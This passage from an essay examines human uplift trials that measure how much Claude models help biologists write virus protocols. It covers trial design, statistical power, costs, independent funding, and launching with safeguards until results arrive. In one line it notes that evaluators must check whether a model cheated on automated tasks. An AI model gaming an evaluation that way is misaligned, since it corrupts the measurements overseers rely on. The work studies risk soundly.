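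The thresholds changed too. In November 2025, a mean below 4.5 critical failures also counted as an important signal. Anthropic lowered this to 1.8 in February 2026, after consulting experts, because it thought the new figure better reflected the difficulty of turning a protocol into laboratory work. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but not the new one. The reason for the change is sound, since even one critical failure ruins the procedure. Still, a reader who checked only whether each model crossed its threshold would miss the improvement.

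### Whether the arms ran at the same time

Each model through Opus 4.5 had its own control group, and Anthropic confirms that both arms had the same deadline in the Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 trials. The Opus 4.6 trial also had a control group, with the same three days as the people using the model. As far as the descriptions show, these are ordinary concurrent comparisons.

The Mythos Preview card is less clear about timing. Anthropic lists four arms: six people with only the internet, ten with Opus 4.6, twelve with a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards, and five runs in which Mythos Preview worked alone. It labels the Opus 4.5 results as coming from an earlier trial, but does not say whether the other arms ran at the same time.

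The Opus 4.6 arm was probably carried over from the February report. Its mean of 6.6 critical failures is identical in both cards. Anthropic had published that figure by 6 February, before it first made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its own staff on 24 February. The six control participants may also have come from the February trial, since Anthropic did not give the size of that control group at the time. If so, they were non-concurrent controls for Mythos Preview.

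The gap would be only a few months, so the internet and people's skill with AI would have had little time to change. Differences in recruits or graders are a bigger concern. The control arm was also too small. A control arm used for several models should be the largest arm, but this one was half the size of the Mythos Preview arm.

Anthropic reports that the protocols written with Mythos Preview were better on average than those written with Opus 4.6, and significantly better than the control group's. People using Mythos Preview had an average of 2.3 fewer critical failures than people using Opus 4.6. If the standard deviation between people was 2 failures, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about 0.5 to 4.1. If it was 3, the interval would run from about minus 0.4 to 5.0, which includes zero. Anthropic could show whether the interval includes zero by publishing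 the standard deviations.

### Anthropic's other trials

Anthropic has run several other trials with people, but they differ too much to extend the series.

| Task | Model | Participants | Control arm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons acquisition plan, up to 2 days | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 8–10 per group | Internet only | 63% ± 13% with Opus 4, 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4, 25% ± 13% without AI |
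| Creative biology report, up to 20 hours | Opus 4.6 | 20 molecular biology PhDs in total | Internet only | About twice the control score |
| Catastrophic scenario, up to 16 hours | Mythos Preview | 10 PhD-level biologists | None described | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
| Catastrophic scenario | Mythos 5 | Five teams of three | None described | No plan free of critical gaps |
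| Novel chemical agent | Mythos 5 | 7 PhD chemists with the model | 3 with internet only | Moderate uplift |

Anthropic gives a measure of spread only for the acquisition trial, and does not say whether the "±" figures are standard deviations, standard errors or confidence limits. The 38-point difference between Opus 4 and the control arm is large on any of these readings, but only about twice its standard error if the figures are standard errors. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 appear to share one control result, since dividing their scores by 25% gives almost exactly the published uplifts of 2.53× and 1.70×. Sonnet 3.7 was tested in an earlier round. Anthropic re-marked the old work under an updated scoring guide, which was the right way to handle the change, and reported an uplift of 1.53×.

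In the creative biology trial, Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, but it does not say whether the Opus 4.5 group took part at the same time. Even if it did, a modest improvement would be easy to miss with about ten people in each arm.

The list of evaluations for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, does not include the virus-protocol trial. In July, Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5 because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change the risk assessment. This is a reasonable way to conserve participants, but it leaves gaps in any record of progress.

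One human exercise was run with Mythos 5 and again with Mythos 5.1. Biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, designed a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a specialist in the field beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams slightly outscored the three others. The first result could have been chance, since non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five even if all six teams had been equally good. The change therefore doesn't suggest that the newer model was less helpful. Neither exercise measures uplift, because neither had a group without AI.

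### What the series shows about progress

The virus-protocol trials give fairly good evidence that Claude models helped trained biologists write better protocols than the internet alone did, but weaker evidence about how fast that help was growing. From Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5, the mean score with AI rose by 66%, or 51% with the revised Opus 4.5 figure. The control score implied by the published ratios rose by only about 11%, so longer deadlines and other changes that affected both arms probably explain only a small part of the improvement.

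The differences between neighbouring models are much less certain. Suppose each trial had ten people per arm and the standard deviation of scores was a third of the mean. The rise from 1.82× to 1.97× between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 would then be compatible with anything from a 28% fall in uplift to a 64% rise. Even the rise from 1.32× to 1.97× since Sonnet 3.7 would be of borderline statistical significance.

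Opus 4.6 appears to have done worse than Opus 4.5, with a lower score and one more critical failure. Its users had three days instead of four, though Anthropic reports that everyone had the same 16 hours of working time. Without an uplift ratio for Opus 4.6, nobody outside the company can tell whether the control group in its trial also did worse. With ten people in each group, the difference could also plausibly be due to chance.

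The series also can't separate the effect of better models from that of more skilled users. A biologist in April 2026 had probably used chatbots far more than one in early 2025, and a control arm without AI doesn't measure how much that experience contributed. Anthropic could test this by giving some participants in the next trial an older model such as Opus 4.5. If critical failures have a standard deviation of 2.5, about 25 people per arm, roughly twice as many as in the Mythos Preview arm, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two failures between the old and new models.

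## Weighing the time saved against the precision lost

A team that tests every new model soon after its release has to divide its participants among more comparisons, so each result becomes less precise. The design determines how much precision is lost. Suppose a team can recruit 300 people a year, and developers release one important model at the start of each quarter.

### Four models and 300 participants

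If the team spends the whole year's budget on one model, 150 people use it and 150 are controls. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome, assumed equal in every arm. The standard error of the estimated uplift is then

σ × √(1/150 + 1/150) = 0.115σ

Four separate quarterly trials have 75 people each, or 37.5 per arm on average, which gives

σ × √(1/37.5 + 1/37.5) = 0.231σ

The standard error doubles because each arm has a quarter as many people. If the team instead compares each model with all 150 people who served as controls during the year, the standard error is

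σ × √(1/37.5 + 1/150) = 0.183σ

This is 58% more than in the single large trial. The table adds two designs in which the team waits for several models and tests them together. The smallest detectable uplift is for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, assuming that 20% of controls succeed. The last column is the average time a tested model waits for its trial to begin.

| Design | People with each model | Controls for each model | Standard error (single trial = 1) | Smallest detectable uplift | Average wait to start |
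|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial of one model | 150 | 150 | 1.00 | 13 points | None |
| Four quarterly trials | 37.5 | 37.5 | 2.00 | 26 points | None |
| Four quarterly trials, controls pooled | 37.5 | 150 | 1.58 | 22 points | None |
| Two batches of two models | 50 | 50 | 1.73 | 22 points | 1.5 months |
| One batch of four models | 60 | 60 | 1.58 | 20 points | 4.5 months |

The pooled design and the single batch have the same standard error when outcomes vary equally across groups. On this pass-or-fail task, the batch has a slightly smaller standard error, because outcomes vary most when the success rate is near 50% and the batch has more people using each model.

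Pooling controls from all four trials improves precision, but only the fourth model gets the full benefit on time, because the later controls don't exist yet when the earlier trials end. The company that made the first model at first gets a result based on 37.5 controls, with double the baseline standard error. The standard error falls to 58% above baseline only when the fourth trial finishes. Changes over the year can also bias the pooled comparison. If control success rose by 2 points each quarter, the first model would look 3 points less helpful than it was, and the last model 3 points more helpful.

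Two batches a year can detect the same 22-point uplift using only concurrent controls. Moving from one yearly batch to two is clearly a better trade than moving from two batches to four quarterly trials. The first change saves three months on average and raises the smallest detectable uplift by 2 points. The second saves only another month and a half and raises it by about 4 more points.

Averaging the four quarterly trials' estimates gives a standard error of 0.231σ/√4, or 0.115σ, the same as the single large trial. A government that wants to know how much the year's models helped people on average would therefore learn as much from four small trials as from one large one. A company that has to decide about one model would have a less precise estimate, with a standard error of 0.231σ.

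Testing more models also gives the team more chances to find a dangerous one. Suppose one of the four models adds 15 percentage points and the others add nothing. A single large trial would detect the dangerous model 90% of the time if the team chose that model to test, but 23% of the time if the team chose at random. Four quarterly trials would detect it 43% of the time, with a 14% chance of at least one false alarm about the other three. Two batches would detect it 52% of the time. The large trial is therefore better than two batches only if the team can use benchmarks and other quick tests to pick the dangerous model at least 58% of the time.

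All of these designs are too small for laboratory tasks that few people complete. If the control success rate were 6.6%, as in the Active Site trial, the single large trial could reliably detect only a rise to about 15% or more, and a quarterly trial only a rise to about 27% or more. Nearly half the time, a quarterly trial would fail to detect a tripling of the success rate.

### Where the weeks go

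The next table divides the wait into six stages. In the first column, the eight weeks of participation and the 26 weeks that follow match Active Site's calendar. All the other figures, including the split within those 26 weeks, are rough assumptions.

| Stage | First laboratory trial (weeks) | Repeat laboratory trial (weeks) | Repeat of a one-day task (weeks) | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
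| Preparation | 24 | 3 | 3 | A reusable protocol |
| Recruitment and training | 8 | 1 | 1 | A standing panel |
| Participation | 8 | 8 | 1 | Only a shorter task |
| Grading | 2 | 1 | 2 | Grading work as it arrives |
| Analysis | 14 | 2 | 2 | Code tested on the previous round |
| Review | 10 | 3 | 3 | Reviewers booked in advance |
| Total | 66 | 18 | 12 | |

Most of the time saved in this example comes from having a panel and a reusable protocol. If the developer shared the model before release, the team could write the appendix and get ethics approval early, which could save up to three more weeks.

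Adaptive and rolling designs don't shorten an eight-week task for participants. Interim looks save no time in either repeat trial, because all participants start at once. A team could cut the task to four weeks, but Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need longer periods, because so few of their participants finished in eight.

Laboratory grading is already fairly quick if the team keeps up with it. Active Site's participants could submit DNA for sequencing every day and usually had the results within 24 hours. The team mixed samples from both arms and tested them in batches to keep assessors from guessing who had AI, and that blinding is worth a short delay.

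Much of the remaining delay comes after the last session, and the methods borrowed from clinical trials barely shorten it. Active Site's analysts wrote their code before they learned who was in which arm, so they could have run the main test almost immediately afterwards. Understanding why people failed takes much longer. In his essay for METR, Righetti asks how a team can search hundreds of pages of chats for the places where the AI gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis of Active Site's transcripts appeared more than 14 months after the last session. A rolling trial should therefore report its main outcome within two or three weeks and publish the explanation later. Companies can act on the first report, and the second can be used to improve the next round's tasks.

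A planned trial at the University of Virginia divides the work differently, between students and a contractor. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) describes a plan to randomly assign roughly 150 advanced biology students to write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols with either an AI model or a web search. The contractor, Signature Science, which RAND interviewed for its paper on uplift trials, will score the protocols and then try to carry them out, without knowing which group wrote them. All the experiments will use harmless organisms and standard cell lines.

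Having students write protocols for professionals to test shortens participation, because the students don't have to learn laboratory technique, but it moves the laboratory work into the grading stage. The team could report the scores first and the laboratory results later. The design measures whether AI helps people write a protocol that professionals can use, but it can't show whether a novice could follow the protocol, which was the question in the Active Site trial.

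### How far models move during the wait

The best current measure of the pace of AI progress comes from software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, the horizon would grow as follows during each delay.

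| Delay | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of laboratory work | 1.4 times |
| 12-week repeat of a one-day task | 1.7 times |
| 18-week repeat laboratory trial | 2.2 times |
| 34 weeks, from Active Site's first session to its paper | 4.5 times |

Cutting the wait from 34 weeks to 18 would avoid more than one doubling of growth during the wait. The result would still describe models from one doubling ago, and about half of that growth would happen during the eight weeks when participants are working.

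The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. For example, counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

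The estimate's implications for misuse are much less clear. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria that a computer can check. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons themselves differ. A time horizon also measures what a model does alone, so a doubling does not imply that novices with the model become twice as likely to finish a biology task. The estimate is most relevant to cyber trials, and for biology it mainly shows that an 18-week-old result may already be out of date.

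Automated tests have delays too. METR says measuring one model's time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but tasks break and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR also skips some releases because its staff can't cover them all. A rolling trial with human participants is unlikely to be faster or to cover more releases.

### Money, staff and room for another arm

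A panel of 300 people would plausibly cost around $3 million a year, based on the Active Site trial, which cost $1.9 million for 153 people. At the same average cost per person, the panel would cost about $3.7 million, but that is probably too high because Righetti says most of the cost is fixed. Adding only the wages of another 147 people to the trial's total gives about $2.5 million, assuming each works 156 hours, the trial's maximum, at $25 an hour. That is too low because it leaves out their materials and laboratory time. The Hewlett Foundation's $3.4 million grant to the University of Virginia is similar in size, though it also pays for research on removing risky knowledge from models.

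Adding another model is as cheap as Righetti suggests only if it doesn't need its own arm. A separate 75-person arm would cost about $290,000 in wages alone at the same assumed rate. Space may be harder to find than money, since Active Site kept its two arms in separate rooms and had to run morning and afternoon sessions to fit everyone in. Four models and a control arm would need five rooms, or more sessions.

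Righetti considers skilled staff the main constraint. He has an interest in saying so, since his essay advertises Active Site's vacancies, but the trial's methods support his view. Hong and colleagues needed two coordinators who knew the assignments and collected samples but took no part in the design, assessment or analysis. They also needed an independent statistician to assign participants and a three-member committee to decide who had attended enough sessions, without knowing which arm each participant was in. One person can't fill all of these roles without weakening the blinding.

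Active Site's job advertisement, *Chief of Staff*, supports the same conclusion. The organisation was recruiting its first chief of staff to help run "complex in-person studies", and most of the job was to build systems that the organisation did not yet have. Active Site had run the largest laboratory trial and still lacked these systems, so a new group would probably need a year or more to get started. A permanent trial would let staff keep what they learned from each round, but it would mean paying them between releases.

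### Independent funding and independent access

Two funders of the Active Site trial, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on its advisory board. Sentinel Bio is a non-profit working to prevent pandemics. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes the Forum as an "industry-supported non-profit". The Forum's members include all three companies whose models participants used. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. However, the team consulted them on parts of the design, and the advisory board authorised publication.

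Nothing suggests that this influenced the result, and the registered outcome and blinded assessment would have made that difficult. The arrangement would be riskier in a permanent trial. A company that pays every year could threaten to stop after a bad result, or press for easier comparisons or slower publication. The Frontier Model Forum itself, in *Latest from the FMF*, calls this kind of research essential for mapping misuse risks and building safeguards, so there is a good case for making companies pay without letting them choose.

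In an essay for METR, Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool their contributions, or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials. The two ideas work well together. Companies could commit money for three years at a time to a fund they don't control. An institute or university could then choose the models and tasks, and a board with no funders on it could decide what is safe to publish. An institute is also better placed than most universities to handle an unreleased model or a classified task, although a change of government could end its support.

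A foundation can remove the financial conflict, as the Hewlett grant does, but one grant pays for only one project. Even a trial with no company money needs the developer's help to get a model without its usual filters or to keep an old version running. A company could delay an unwelcome trial by refusing access. Governments could legally require developers of the most capable models to provide it. Until they do, a trial's report should name every developer that refused access.

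### A few large trials or many small ones

Only a large trial can give much reassurance. Suppose the success rate is 20% with or without a model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±18 percentage points in a quarterly trial with 37.5 people per arm, and ±9 in the single trial with 150 per arm. Neither result would rule out a 5-point rise, but the larger trial comes much closer.

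A large trial also produces findings that stay useful after the models it tested are out of date. Righetti says the Active Site trial settled a major disagreement about how well novices do without AI. That finding should hold for longer than the result for any one chatbot, though better web pages will eventually change it. A large trial can also help a team build quicker tests. The Active Site project described by MATS would build a simulation to run on each new model and forecast when real-world uplift might rise. The team would need results from real people to check the forecasts.

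Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Righetti reports that the trial's result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The main surprise was how few people finished in either arm. A much smaller pilot could have shown that, so this is a weaker argument for large trials than it appears.

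Frequent small trials can catch a sudden jump in the success rate. If a new model raised it from 20% to 60%, a quarterly trial would detect the increase about 99% of the time. A company that had to wait for a yearly trial could leave such a model without adequate safeguards for months. Hong and colleagues argue for continuous testing with people in laboratories, because a judgement based on current models won't stay correct. Active Site likewise concluded from its trial that laboratory measurement should be ongoing.

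The usual objection is that small trials can give false reassurance. After four non-significant results in a row, a company may take them as evidence of safety, even though each trial would have missed a 15-point rise more than half the time. Companies can avoid this mistake by using small trials only to warn of increased risk, never to justify relaxing safeguards.

With a budget of 300 people, two batches a year are the best compromise for short tasks. For an eight-week laboratory task with low success rates, the team should put the whole budget into one trial and use quick tests to choose the model. The team may even need to combine two years' budgets.

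### Safeguards before results

If an 18-week trial starts when a model is released, its results come too late to protect anyone during those 18 weeks. A company can avoid that gap in protection by launching the model with strong safeguards and relaxing them only if trial results support doing so.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to help people cause harm. Let *p* be the probability that it gives material uplift. Let *C* be the weekly cost of restricting a harmless model, mainly through refusing legitimate scientists, and *H* the expected weekly harm from leaving a dangerous model unrestricted. If the safeguards work perfectly, keeping them on has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C* a week, and leaving them off has an expected cost of *pH*. Keeping them on is better when

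*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

If *H* is 20 times *C*, the company should keep the safeguards on whenever the probability of material uplift is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the safeguards prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. The trial's length does not change these thresholds, because a longer wait increases both costs by the same factor. A slow trial therefore does not justify launching without safeguards. Faster results are valuable because they reduce the cost of a wrong decision.

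The main objection to using filters early is that they block useful science. Righetti answers that early use gives developers time to test the filters under attack and learn from customers' complaints, which should reduce wrongly refused questions. He distinguishes when to start building a safeguard from when it has to work reliably, two decisions that companies often treat as one. Building should start long before the trial.

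Companies that always launch with safeguards would still have reason to pay for trials, because the results could affect later decisions. A company would need evidence to relax a filter, and a finding of large uplift could justify stronger measures, such as checking users' identities. People can remove the safeguards from a model with downloadable weights, so acting early in that case means holding back the weights until a trial has finished.

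### A checklist for reading a rolling trial's report

| Check | Be cautious if |
|---|---|
| The model's exact version, settings and dates of use | The report gives only a product name |
| The number of people and successes in every arm | It gives only a ratio or a percentage |
| The result with concurrent controls alone | Earlier controls are mixed in and nobody shows the result without them |
| The confidence interval and the smallest uplift the trial could detect | The authors treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety |
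| A main outcome registered before the arm opened | The headline comes from a secondary or later analysis |
| The number of interim looks and the registered stopping rule | The trial stopped early and the estimate has no correction |
| Every model that entered, and the rule for choosing them | A model has disappeared between rounds without explanation |
| How many people declined, dropped out or secretly used AI | The figures cover only people who finished |
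| How many participants had done a similar task before | The report calls returning participants novices |
| Changes to tasks, grading or pay since the last round | The authors present a trend across rounds as the effect of better models |
| The time from the model's release to the result | A newer model has replaced it and the conclusions do not mention this |
| Who paid, who supplied the model and who approved publication | The developer could choose the task or block the report |
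| The decision that the result was meant to inform | The company set its threshold after seeing the data |
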